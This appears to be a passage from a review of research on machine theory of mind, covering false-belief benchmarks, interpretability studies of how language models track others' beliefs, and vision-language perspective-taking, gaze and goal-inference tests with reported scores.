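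MiniMax-M2.5 was the best of 18 models at judging whether the character should change her belief, scoring 86.05%, while three graduate students averaged 94.29%. The gap was wider when the question was what the character now believed. The best model on that question, Kimi-K2-Thinking, scored 75.4%, and the students scored 93.83%.

Most models erred by treating weak evidence as enough for the character to form a new belief. Even MiniMax-M2.5 was 46 percentage points better at accepting good evidence than at rejecting evidence that was relevant but too weak. When the evidence was too weak in this way, about half of all the models' answers attributed the new belief to the character, and another quarter described her as unsure.

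Answering that Noor is unsure is not obviously wrong. If a belief is a probability, seeing a nearby carton of almond milk should slightly raise the probability she gives to almond milk, and Chan and colleagues accept that she might become less confident. Answers that she fully holds the new belief are harder to defend. An observer with the same tendency would assume that a shopper who glanced at a shelf knew everything on it, and would infer too much about her preferences from what she left there.

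### Predicting what a mistaken person will do

Riemer and colleagues (2025) object that the usual benchmarks test whether a model can predict someone's mental state but not whether it can use that prediction. According to Ackerman, they found that models did much worse when they had to apply theory of mind in a repeated game.

Models can also fail at the simpler step of predicting a person's action from their belief. *SimpleToM* (2024), by Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, is a set of short everyday stories in which a character lacks some information. Models answer questions about what the character knows, what the character will do, and whether that behaviour is reasonable. The researchers describe a "jarring gap" between the models' answers about mental states and their answers about behaviour.

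BigToM, an earlier set of stories, suggests how large the gap between predicting beliefs and predicting actions can be. Wilf and colleagues cite a score of 12.5% for GPT-3.5-Turbo on questions about what a character with a false belief will do. Each question has two options, so the model usually predicted the action that would suit the facts. In their own test, with half the questions on such characters' beliefs and half on their actions, it scored 41%. If it did as badly on the action questions there, it must have got nearly 70% of the belief questions right.

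This gap matters for inferring preferences, which means reasoning backward from a person's actions using the same link between beliefs and actions. A model might correctly say that the woman with the boxes thinks the chocolate is on the left, but still predict her actions from where the chocolate really is. Its correct answer about her belief would then not affect what it inferred about her preferences.

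### Acting on what someone else believes

Ackerman answered the objection about use with a game in which models have to act. A model reads who enters and leaves a room and which objects people put into which containers. It may then tell another player something, ask another player something, or pass. Telling or asking loses half a point. At the end, one player has to name what is in a particular container, and a correct answer earns that player's team a point.

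Suppose the player who has to answer is the model's teammate. If the teammate was out of the room when someone switched the contents, telling them about the switch turns a wrong answer into a right one, for a net gain of half a point. If the teammate already knows, telling them loses half a point. The model therefore has to work out what the teammate saw without being asked.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. When they had to choose an action immediately, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, but some of the most recent ones matched the human players on the tasks about other people's knowledge and beliefs. When models could write out their reasoning first, even many older ones did well on these tasks, and the best were nearly perfect. Without reasoning, models typically erred by telling people things when it was better to pass.

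For the human baseline, Ackerman recruited only ten people from online groups about AI alignment and did not consider them typical. The baseline mainly shows that people can understand the game.

In a further experiment, adding irrelevant events to a story had little consistent effect on the recent models that succeeded without reasoning, but adding events that changed what a player knew or believed made them less accurate. If these models relied only on word statistics, the two kinds of addition would be less likely to affect them differently, so the models were probably keeping track of what the players knew.

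*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 251 people with 2,099 separate runs of models in two games. In the first, the player was an employee who chose each round whether to work or shirk. A program played the employer, choosing whether to inspect and adjusting to what the player seemed to expect. GPT-5 averaged 26.6 points a round, which was not significantly different from people's results.

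Other models did much worse until the researchers had them predict the employer's choice before making their own.

| Model | Points per round, ordinary prompt | Points per round, predicting first | Accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | At chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |

All three models earned far more when they predicted first, but only GPT-4.1 predicted well. Gemini's predictions were less accurate than a coin toss, yet its earnings rose by more than half. Sohail and colleagues found that groups that changed their choice more often from round to round tended to earn more, so the new prompt may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive. A high score in this game is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood its opponent.

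The second game was a version of rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned to different depths about the player's next move. GPT-5 adapted to each program and did better than people. This is stronger evidence because no single strategy works against all the programs.

In both studies, the rules given to the model stated the other players' goals, so it had to infer what those players knew or expected, but not what they wanted.

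## What happens inside language models that pass false-belief tests

Suppose a food truck moves while Alice is away, and a language model correctly answers that she will look for it on the old street. The model may be recalling similar stories, working out what she believes, or using a more general method that applies to anything that can go out of date. All three would produce the same answer here, but they might produce different answers to less familiar stories.

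Some questions can also be answered correctly by a shortcut. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) calls a question about what one character thinks another believes "shortcut-solvable" if, for example, the answer happens to match the facts. Researchers can investigate whether a model uses a shortcut by reading its internal activity and, more usefully, by changing it.

### Reading beliefs from a model's activity

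A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. A series of layers revises these numbers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. For example, a head might copy the name of a street from the story to the end of a question.

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for beliefs in the attention heads of Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker replaces the milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one version of the story. They followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". For each head, they then trained simple classifiers called linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the head's activations,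 to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor would think so.

Probes on many attention heads could predict whether the statement was true. When predicting whether Noor believed it, most probes did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. For example, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) report in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* that a probe on the token for a colour perfectly distinguished sentences describing a belief from those describing reality. But the part of the activations that controlled the model's answers about beliefs had almost as much control over its answers about reality. The model selected between the two elsewhere, at the end of the question.

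Zhu and colleagues therefore also pushed the activations of the most informative heads in the direction that the probes associated with the character believing a false statement. Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, while its accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 95% to 85%. Pushing in random directions had almost no effect.

The share of stories that Mistral got right in both versions rose from 31% to 58%, so it became better at telling the versions apart. The same intervention on DeepSeek-7B raised false-belief accuracy from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories it got right in both versions only rose from 37% to 38%. DeepSeek seems to have become more likely to give the outdated answer whether or not the character had seen the change.

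Zhu and colleagues also tried the direction on questions about what a character believes given what they did, which is closer to inferring a preference. Mistral's accuracy rose from 22% to 38% for false beliefs and fell from 91% to 73% for true ones. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), later work found that models' representations of other people's beliefs change with the wording of the prompt, even when the wording should not matter. The models' representations of the facts are more stable.

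### Tracing how a model finds the answer

Researchers also use activation patching, in which they run a model on two stories and copy activations from one run into the other at a chosen point. If the answer changes as a theory predicts, the copied activations probably have the role described in the theory.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used patching to trace how Llama-3-70B-Instruct keeps track of characters, objects and contents. Suppose Bob fills a jar with beer, Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model answers in three steps:

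1. It marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story, and stores the markers for Carla and the cup with the word "coffee".
2. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it uses their markers to find the marker of the matching drink.
3. It uses the drink's marker to fetch the word itself.

They call the second and third steps lookbacks, because attention heads look back from the question to something stored earlier.

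To test this, they used another story in which the right answer was tea, the first drink mentioned. When they copied the final token's activations from that story into the original between layers 34 and 52, the model's answer changed from coffee to beer. Beer was the first drink in the original story, but it was not the right answer to either question, so the activations must have held something like "the first drink" rather than the word "tea". Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", so by then the model had retrieved the word.

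Prakash and colleagues then added a sentence stating whether one character could observe the other. If Bob cannot see what Carla does, the model should answer "unknown" when asked what Bob believes is in the cup. When the researchers replaced the activations for this sentence with those from a story where Bob could see Carla, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. The model therefore used the information about who could see whom, but the story stated this information, so the model did not have to infer it. The researchers are not sure exactly what the model retrieves at this step, and they analysed only stories for which it had answered correctly.

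### Beliefs, photographs and computer code

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) tests whether models use the same mechanisms for false beliefs as for outdated photographs and copied data in Python code. A photograph can go out of date, as a belief can, but reporting what it shows doesn't require taking another person's perspective. In people, one brain region responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, and many researchers take this as evidence that the brain has mechanisms dedicated to thinking about minds.

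| Task | Outdated version | Up-to-date version | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice leaves before Bob moves the food truck | Alice watches Bob move it | Where would Alice go to find the truck? |
| Photograph | Someone photographs the truck before the move | Someone photographs it after the move | Where does the photograph show the truck? |
| Code | *b* is a separate copy of list *a*, and then *a* changes | *b* is another name for list *a*, and then *a* changes | What is a given item in *b*? |

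The study, from November 2026, used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 1,920 attention heads, and repeated some of the analyses on Gemma-2-27B-it. The main method was causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a change in the answer passes through one part of the model. The researchers ran the model on one prompt, recorded a single head's output at the final token, and put that output into a run on a second prompt. The head's effect is

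(predicted answer's score − original answer's score, after the swap) − (the same difference before the swap)

The scores are logits, the numbers that a model converts into probabilities. Raising one answer's logit by 1 relative to another's multiplies the odds of the first answer over the second by about 2.7.

Suppose that in one story Alice misses the truck's move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane, and in another she watches it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue. The right answer to both is Elm Avenue. If a head carries only the answer, copying its output from the first story into the second should have no effect. If it signals that Alice's information is out of date, the copied output should push the model towards Juniper Lane, which is wrong for both stories.

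Heads that behaved this way lay mostly in layers 29 to 35 of Qwen. Other pairs of stories changed the answer but not whether Alice was up to date. The heads that mattered for those pairs lay mostly in layers 36 to 46, and only five heads belonged to both groups. When a pair changed both, the sum of each head's two separate effects correlated at 0.98 with its combined effect across all the heads. Sahin and colleagues conclude that the earlier heads detect when a representation differs from the world, and the later ones retrieve the answer.

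The divergence heads were largely the same for all three tasks. Across all heads, the effects for beliefs correlated at 0.87 with those for code and at 0.76 with those for photographs.

For each task, the researchers then found the direction in which these heads' outputs differed between outdated and up-to-date prompts, and shifted the outputs in that direction on the other tasks. The table gives each direction's effect on a task as a percentage of the effect of that task's own direction.

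| Prompts | Direction from beliefs | Direction from photographs | Direction from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

A direction learned from Python code had three-quarters of the full effect on answers about Alice, even though code contains no story characters. But the code direction had much less effect on answers about photographs, and neither of the other directions had much effect on answers about code, so the mechanisms for these tasks only partly overlap.

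The outdated location always came first in the stories, so these heads might just have signalled that the answer was the first location. The researchers tested this with code, where they could vary position separately. The effects were about as strong when the right answers were at the same position in both prompts, so position does not explain them.

They also tested whether the divergence signal controls which location the later heads attend to. When they changed the signal just before those heads, the heads' attention moved from the old location to the current one, or the reverse. The model's answer changed less often than the attention did. Removing the signal made the model switch to the other location in only 5% of false-belief stories, and adding it did so in 31% of true-belief stories. Redirecting attention is probably one of several ways the signal affects the answer.

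### Seeing or only a mismatch

The divergence heads do not seem to represent seeing itself, since the code task involves no seeing and, in one of the belief stories, Jennifer learns about a friend's new hair colour by phone. To produce the divergence signal, the model must use the information that Alice couldn't see the truck, but Sahin and colleagues did not trace how.

Steele and colleagues more directly tested the effect of what a character sees. In their stories, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. When they changed whom Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer about her belief in 99% of cases. When the text simply stated what a character believed, adding a sentence about what she saw made no difference. The model nevertheless relied on largely the same part of its activations for beliefs based on what a character saw and beliefs stated in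 the text.

These models therefore use descriptions of what someone saw, but handle the resulting belief much as they handle other information that may differ from reality. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found in *One mechanism for many mental spaces* that models use the same mechanism to select what is true in a belief, a film, the past or a hypothetical situation. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) also points to shared machinery, since changing a very small set of parameters that matter for theory of mind damaged general language understanding.

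Some evidence suggests that some parts are more specialised. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had an AI system design and run experiments on Pythia-1B, a small language model. The prompts stated that someone believed something false, for example that the 2026 World Cup final was in Los Angeles. Switching off a single attention head cut the model's accuracy about such beliefs from 86% to 34%, but barely affected how well it predicted ordinary text. Switching off a few other heads cut its accuracy about the facts from 78% to 21% and raised its accuracy about beliefs to 100%.

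However, this experiment compared beliefs with facts, not with photographs. A head that helps the model repeat whatever the prompt attributes to a source, such as a caption or an old map, could produce the same result. The prompts also stated each belief outright, so the model did not have to infer it from what someone had seen.

### If the mechanism is general

A general mechanism might be sufficient for inferring preferences. To interpret the choice of the woman who missed the swap between the two boxes, an observer has to use the boxes' old contents, and it doesn't matter whether the observer would use the same method for an old photograph. Sahin and colleagues ask what Alice will do, given that she wants tacos from the truck. A model that can predict this could, in principle, infer her preferences by inverse planning. A general mechanism might even be more useful than a specialised one,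 because it could also apply to people who rely on old maps or reports.

But the mechanism may also be fragile. The experiments compare outdated information with current information, while the woman's choice depends on how sure she is about what each box contains. The tests Sahin and colleagues used had only two possible answers and never required keeping several people's beliefs apart. They also cite a study in which GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% on false-belief stories chosen to be difficult.

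Tracking things by their order also becomes less reliable as their number grows. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave models lists of up to 20 groups of linked items, such as people and the foods they love. For groups in the middle of a long list, position accounted for only about 20% of a model's behaviour, and the model relied more on other ways of finding the answer. A shopper's view of a long page of products is more like these lists than like a story with two streets.

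An observer also has to represent what someone wants separately from what they believe. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) suggests a way to tell the two apart inside a model. A belief should depend on what the person has observed, while a desire should not, but both should help predict what the person does. Sahin and colleagues kept Alice's desire the same throughout, so their results do not show whether a model could infer it. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a system that uses a record of someone's movements to give separate probabilities for their beliefs and desires, so researchers can change one without changing the other.

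Researchers could give a language model two versions of the story of the two boxes, one where the woman saw the swap and one where she missed it. They would ask which food she prefers and exchange the outputs of the divergence heads between the two versions. If the model's answer switched between raisins and chocolate, the model would be using the general mechanism to infer her preference. If the exchange changed only its answers about what she believes, the model would be inferring her preference in some other way.

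## Perspective-taking tests of vision-language models

The stories in the last two sections mostly state who was in the room and who saw what. A system that watches people through a camera has to work this out from the picture. Researchers have tested whether vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can do this, using pictures adapted from psychology experiments.

### Whether someone sees a symbol, and how it looks to them

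In March 2026, Prunty and colleagues used one kind of picture to test both levels of perspective-taking. Each picture shows a room from above, with a person in the middle and a symbol, such as a 6, on the floor. The level-1 question is whether the person can see the symbol, which depends on whether it is in front of or behind them. The level-2 question is which symbol the person sees. Someone facing the bottom of the picture sees a 9 where the viewer sees a 6, so a model that answers from the viewer's perspective is wrong.

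### A card with a monkey behind it

In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (February 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues tested level 2 perspective-taking with FlipSet, a set of 28 short character strings. Each image shows a card with a string on it, such as 81, and a plush monkey on the far side. The model has to choose what the monkey sees. For this card, the options are 18, the correct answer, which is 81 rotated 180 degrees; 81, the camera's view; 78, which resembles the correct answer; and 87, which is unrelated. Each model answered 336 questions, 12 for each string with the options in different orders.

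The researchers tested 103 publicly available models, including 15 Llama models, 12 LLaVA models and fewer from InternVL, DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen. Average accuracy was 9.0%, compared with 25% for guessing, and 91.3% of the models scored below chance. The best, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 33.9%. Models gave the camera's view in 75.9% of all answers, and these answers made up about 83% of their errors.

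Wang and colleagues then gave 24 of the models two simpler tasks with the same cards. The models averaged 90.4% on a question about visibility and 26.1% when they had to rotate the string with no monkey, compared with 10.3% on the original question. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can recognise that another view differs and can rotate a string, but can't combine the two.

The averages are weak evidence for this. The researchers call the visibility question a test of theory of mind, but it isn't about beliefs. The average rotation score, 26.1%, is also barely better than guessing, so the average model had almost no rotation skill to combine with anything else. The stronger models are better evidence. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered every visibility question correctly and rotated strings correctly 50.5% of the time. If it had used both abilities, it should have scored about 50% on the monkey's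 view, but it scored 33.9%. InternVL2.5-38B showed a similar gap.

The scoring also doesn't match the scene. The card stands upright with the monkey behind it, so the monkey would see the back of the card, or a mirror image of the string if the ink showed through. The scoring instead assumes the string is turned upside down, as if the card lay flat between the monkey and the camera. In one of the paper's examples, the card shows a q and DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat answers p, its mirror image. The scoring counts this as an error because the expected answer is b.

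The accuracy figures may therefore be too low. The share of egocentric answers is more reliable, since the camera's view is wrong on either reading. But no answer option was a blank card, so some models may simply have reported what was printed on the card in the image.

### A figure turned to any angle

Prunty and colleagues rotated the person in their images through a full circle, which shows whether a model can work out any view or only the easy ones. They tested four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 on 15,000 images. Two, o3 and o4-mini, are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The table gives the four models' accuracy at identifying which symbol the person sees, by the angle between the person's view and the model's.

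| Model | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 51% | 21% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 28% | 34% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 45% | 28% | 32% | 57% |
| o3 | 60% | 37% | 33% | 72% |

GPT-4o-mini seems to have answered from the image's viewpoint, which gives the right answer when the person's view matches it and the wrong one when the person's view is opposite. The reasoning models did best in these two cases. Prunty and colleagues suspect that these models used a simple rule, such as turning a 6 into a 9 when the person faces the other way, which fails at the angles in between.

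The models did better on level 1. When asked whether the person could see the symbol, o4-mini was right at least 98% of the time for matching and opposite views, and a little over 80% in between. On a harder level-2 task, with one symbol on each side of the person, every model's accuracy fell steeply as the views diverged. GPT-4o fell from 75% to 2%, and o3 fell from 77% to 31%, which is close to chance.

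Some of these errors arose before any change of perspective. An arrow in the picture showed which way the person was facing, but o3 correctly named the colour of the wall in front of them only 72% of the time, or 80% excluding cases where the person faced a corner.

Extra reasoning seems to have helped when the views were opposite but hardly at all for views in between, where o3 and GPT-4o scored about the same. But this compares different models, and all four could write out reasoning before answering. Giving one model different amounts of time to reason would be a better test.

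Prunty and colleagues describe the models' trouble with intermediate angles as unlike human performance. They tested no people and based the comparison on earlier studies, in which adults were highly accurate on this task and became slower as the angle grew. But the pattern is not unique to machines, because the four-year-olds whom Ding and colleagues tested also did worse at 90 degrees than at 180.

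### A partner whose view is blocked

In the Director Task, a model and a partner called the "director" are on opposite sides of a shelf with 16 cells. Some cells have opaque backs, so the director can't see what is in them. If the director asks for the smallest star and the smallest one is in one of those cells, he must mean the smallest star he can see. The task is close to preference inference, because the model has to combine what the director says with what he can see to work out which object he wants.

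Accuracy was lower when a hidden object fitted the description than when none did, falling from 98% to 59% for o3, from 93% to 50% for o4-mini, and from 61% to 20% for GPT-4o.

Poor vision does not explain this. Prunty and colleagues also presented the shelves as text, with the word "BLOCKED" in each cell that the director could not see into. Average accuracy still fell from 95% to 42% when an object hidden from the director fitted the description. Jung and colleagues found the same difficulty using stories.

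The director also asked for objects by their position "from my point of view". Top and bottom are the same from both sides of the shelf, but left and right are reversed. o4-mini answered correctly 76% of the time for top and bottom, but only 11% for left and right. o3 answered correctly 85% and 77% of the time, so it could usually reverse left and right even though it often failed to ignore hidden objects.

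### Where a person is looking

Outside the laboratory, observers usually judge what someone is looking at from the person's head and eyes. In *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested models on this with 1,360 photographs of a man at a table looking at one of two to four objects. His head faced that object in some photographs and a different one in others.

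The table gives accuracy on photographs in which he held his head naturally. The scores for people come from 59 participants who saw a similar set. Gaze-LLE is a program specialised for finding where people are looking.

| | Two objects | Three objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| Gaze-LLE | 78% | 67% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 (late 2025) | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

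When a person's head and eyes pointed at different objects, GPT-5.2 chose the object the head faced more often than the one the eyes were looking at. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that it used eye direction at all. They told the models to answer without reasoning, which may have lowered their scores. Sharper images did not improve GPT-5.2's performance.

The researchers think the main cause is that the training data has too few pictures in which the eyes are clearly visible and point in a different direction from the head. After further training on their photographs, Gaze-LLE's accuracy on the misleading cases rose from 16% to 34%.

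Models do better on ordinary photographs. In *Eyes on VLM*, Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues (May 2026) asked models to mark the point that someone in a picture was looking at. Across 1,000 photographs, Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction wrong by an average of 16.4 degrees and GPT-5.4 by 22.4 degrees. The best specialised program was wrong by 11 degrees, about the same as a person. If a shopper stands two metres from a shelf and the camera sees them from the side, an error of 16 degrees is nearly 60 centimetres at the shelf, enough for a model to pick the wrong product.

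Adding worked examples with step-by-step reasoning to the prompt cut the average error of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, from 48.5 degrees to 30.7. Training the model on gaze data reduced its error to about 14 degrees, lower than that of either larger model.

### Rebuilding the scene from another position

If models tend to answer from the camera's position, one remedy is to convert the scene to the other person's viewpoint before the model answers. *Perspective-Aware Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Mental Imagery Simulation* (2025) describes a method for doing this, called Abstract Perspective Change (APC). Separate vision programs find the objects in a picture and estimate which way they face. APC uses their output to build a simplified scene, works out where everything is from the other person's position, and gives the result to the model. The paper reports significant improvements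 over several other approaches.

*LeRF* (Xiao, Jia and colleagues, September 2026) presents a simpler method. The model marks where the other person is and draws arrows on the picture for that person's front, left and up. It then looks at the marked picture and answers. The researchers first trained models to place the arrows and then rewarded them for correct answers.

The table gives accuracy on questions from the camera's position, from that of someone or something in the picture, and from an imagined position.

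| Model | Camera | Someone or something in the picture | Imagined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81% | 56% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84% | 48% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 47% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with APC | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with LeRF | 74% | 54% | 56% |

LeRF raised Qwen's accuracy by 7 points for positions in the picture and 11 points for imagined ones, but lowered it by 6 points for the camera's position. APC made Qwen much less accurate on all three kinds of position. Xiao and colleagues point out that APC transforms the scene even when the question needs no change of viewpoint, and that errors from its separate programs can add up. They were testing a method that competes with their own, though, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

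When the researchers turned LeRF's arrows by 90 degrees before the model saw them, overall accuracy fell only from 58% to 54%. A version trained and tested without arrows scored 57%. Most of LeRF's improvement therefore came from training, although the arrows did help with imagined positions.

Another approach adds viewpoint information to the tokens a model processes. *OrientSAM* (2026) reports that Leonard and Murray improved perspective-taking scores with tokens for a figure's body position and rotation.

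### Frontier models in simulated homes

The most recent results are from *SpatialToM* (Yin, Hong and colleagues, November 2026), which tested models on 1,172 questions about two agents moving around simulated homes. The model sees through one agent's camera and has to work out what the other agent sees, knows or will do.

| Question about the other agent | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Guessing |
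|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object can it see? | 82% | 75% | 53% | 25% |
| Which object is hidden from it? | 71% | 65% | 48% | 25% |
| Which picture shows its view? | 65% | 53% | 42% | 25% |
| What has it seen so far? | 42% | 61% | 36% | 13% |
| Where does it think a moved object is? | 43% | 23% | 20% | 20% |

All three models did much better than chance on questions about what the other agent could see, but made many mistakes. The last question was harder. The other agent had seen two similar objects, such as two bottles, before one of them moved, and it did not always see enough to know which one had moved. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did little or no better than guessing on this question.

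Yin and colleagues also had the models keep written notes on what each agent had seen. This raised Gemini's score on moved objects from 43% to 71% but did not help GPT-6 Astra. When the notes were a structured map, all the models became worse at judging what was hidden, possibly because mistakes about visibility stayed in the map.

The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a text record of where everything was and what each agent had done, in place of the videos, to find out how many of its errors came from misreading the scene. The model's score on 280 questions rose from 61% to 87%, and its accuracy at choosing the right picture of the other agent's view rose from 55% to 90%. So most of its errors about views came from misreading the scene.

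On questions about moved objects, GPT-6 Astra's score rose only from 25% to 45%. The right answer to 14 of these questions was that the other agent could not know where the object was, and the model gave that answer to five of them.

A model may correctly predict what its partner will do but not use that prediction when planning its own action. In two further videos, both agents had to fetch an object at the same time without talking. GPT-6 correctly predicted which cabinet its partner would go to in each video, but its own choice of cabinet was the same in both videos, so in one of them both agents went for the same object. Two videos are too few to show how often this happens.

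*Same Space or Not* (October 2026) tests whether models can find contradictions between four camera views of a place. GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 39.7%, while people scored 83.3%. The test does not require inferring what someone else sees, but a model that cannot fit camera views together will probably also struggle to work out what a person across the room sees.

### From artificial scenes to homes, roads and workplaces

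Artificial scenes let researchers change one thing at a time and know the right answer exactly. This makes them useful for finding out why a model fails, but not for estimating how often it would fail in daily life. Gaze-LLE is nearly as accurate as people on ordinary photographs but did much worse than people on Zhang and colleagues' controlled ones. In ordinary photographs, people usually turn their heads towards what they are looking at, and the surroundings provide further clues.

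A system that relies on head direction may therefore work well most of the time in a shop or on a street, but fail when someone glances sideways. Such glances can matter a great deal, because a pedestrian may notice a car without turning their head, and a shopper who glances at a cheaper product before taking a more expensive one has shown that they knew about both.

Simulated homes also leave out inattention. Yin and colleagues use an agent's position and the objects blocking its view to calculate what it can see, then apply fixed rules to determine what it knows. A real person can face a shelf and not notice half of what is on it, like the shopper who saw only the peanuts in the flashy packet. A model with a perfect score in the simulator could therefore still overestimate what people in a real kitchen know.

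Perspective-taking might be easier in some workplaces than the tests suggest. A warehouse may already have a map of its shelves and a record of where its workers are, much like the text record that helped GPT-6 Astra so much. Most homes have nothing similar, and on a road the positions of people and vehicles change constantly.

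## Models asked to infer goals from actions based on false beliefs

Most of the tests described so far are about what someone sees, believes or will do. A few are about what the person wants, and the right answer depends on what the person has seen.

### A man walking towards a kitchen cabinet

*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 600 two-choice questions about 134 videos of simulated people searching apartments for everyday objects. The text accompanying each video lists what is in every cabinet and appliance and what the person has done so far. The person can see everything in the room except the contents of closed containers, so the model has information that the person lacks.

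In one question, Mark is in a kitchen with twelve closed containers: eight cabinets, a fridge, an oven, a microwave and a dishwasher. The seventh cabinet holds a water glass, and the fridge holds two cupcakes. Mark walks towards the seventh cabinet. The question states that Mark thinks there is no water glass in that cabinet, and asks whether he is more likely to be trying to get a water glass or a cupcake.

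The right answer is a cupcake. Mark thinks the cabinet does not contain a water glass, so he would have no reason to walk to it if he wanted one. He might go there for a cupcake, because he has not looked inside and may think it holds one.

An observer who assumes that Mark knows where everything is would reach the opposite conclusion. Such an observer would expect Mark to go to the fridge for a cupcake and to the seventh cabinet for a water glass, and so would infer from his going to the cabinet that he wants the glass. If Mark had no idea where either object was and picked a container at random, he would choose the seventh cabinet one time in twelve whichever object he wanted, so an observer could infer nothing about his goal from that choice.

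A household robot that thought Mark wanted the glass would leave him alone, since he seems to be going to the right place. If it worked out that he wanted a cupcake, it could tell him to try the fridge.

The question about Mark states his belief, but other questions require the model to track what the person has learned. In one, Mary opens and closes five containers, then a cabinet that holds a bag of chips, and the model has to infer whether she wants the chips or a condiment bottle. She probably wants the bottle, because she saw the chips and left them, and she has not yet opened the microwave that holds the bottle.

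### How people and models scored

Jin and colleagues compared people and general AI models with their own program, BIP-ALM, which uses inverse planning like the food-truck model. BIP-ALM lists the places where the person might expect to find an object, and removes a place once the person has seen that the object is not there. A small language model, fine-tuned on simulated household activity, then estimates how likely each of the person's actions would be, given that list and a possible goal. BIP-ALM chooses the answer that makes the actions more likely. In one example, it estimated that a woman was 1.82 times as likely to open a microwave if she thought the water glass she wanted was inside as she was if she thought it was not.

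The table gives accuracy when people and models had both the video and the text. Guessing would give 50%.

| Question | People | GPT-4V | BIP-ALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, when it is true | 96% | 94% | 88% |
| Belief, when it is false | 97% | 13% | 68% |
| Belief, after a longer search | 100% | 59% | 85% |
| Goal, given a true belief | 90% | 56% | 63% |
| Goal, given a false belief | 92% | 27% | 77% |
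| Goal, after looking inside a container | 83% | 4% | 72% |
| Goal, given where the person is heading | 89% | 52% | 80% |

GPT-4V did much worse than guessing when the person had a false belief. A model would score this low if it assumed that people know what is inside closed containers.

GPT-4V did even worse on questions like the one about Mary. Jin and colleagues suspect that it assumed the goal had to be something in the container the person had just opened. The text may be part of the reason, because it says that Mary opened and closed the cabinet but not that she took nothing. People who read the text without watching the video answered only 65% of these questions correctly.

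The questions about goals given a false belief also have a weakness, because the right answer is always the object that the stated belief does not mention, and a model can learn to pick that object. When GPT-4 read only the text, two worked examples raised its score on these questions from 43% to 100%, but it got every question like Mary's wrong. Prompting it to reason step by step, without examples, lowered its score on the false-belief questions to 5%.

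The way the test was built also favours inverse planning. The researchers decided which answers were right using an ideal observer with access to the planner that had produced the simulated people's actions. They also trained BIP-ALM's language model on 1,000 videos made in the same way, and the program's overall score fell from 77% to 60% without that training. But people agreed with the official answers 93% of the time, so the answers are not just a product of the simulator. BIP-ALM also scored 77%, compared with 49% for GPT-4V, in a smaller test in which three people steered the figure through two new apartments.

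### Mistaken helpers

Assuming that a person's beliefs are true can make a helpful person look hostile. *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) contains 900 questions about pairs of simulated people in a home. In one scene, Kevin is looking for a magazine, and Jessica tells him to try the bedroom cabinet, but he doesn't find it there. Jessica was probably trying to hinder him if she knew what was in the cabinet, but she was trying to help if she thought the magazine was there.

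The behaviour alone isn't enough to tell which it was, so each question supplies some of the missing information. This one states that Jessica knows what is in the cabinet and asks whether she is helping, hindering or indifferent. Other questions state the person's intention and ask what they believed. A third kind asks what one person thought another wanted. For example, David puts a book on a desk and Sarah moves it to a coffee table. If she meant to help, she must have thought he wanted it on the coffee table.

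Each question has three options, so guessing would give 33%.

| | Belief | Helping or hindering | Belief about another's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 94% | 87% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79% | 44% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 40% | 44% |
| LIMP | 93% | 68% | 69% |

The questions are balanced between true and false beliefs, but the published scores combine the two. Shi and colleagues report that the general models often did not distinguish deliberate hindering from a failed attempt to help.

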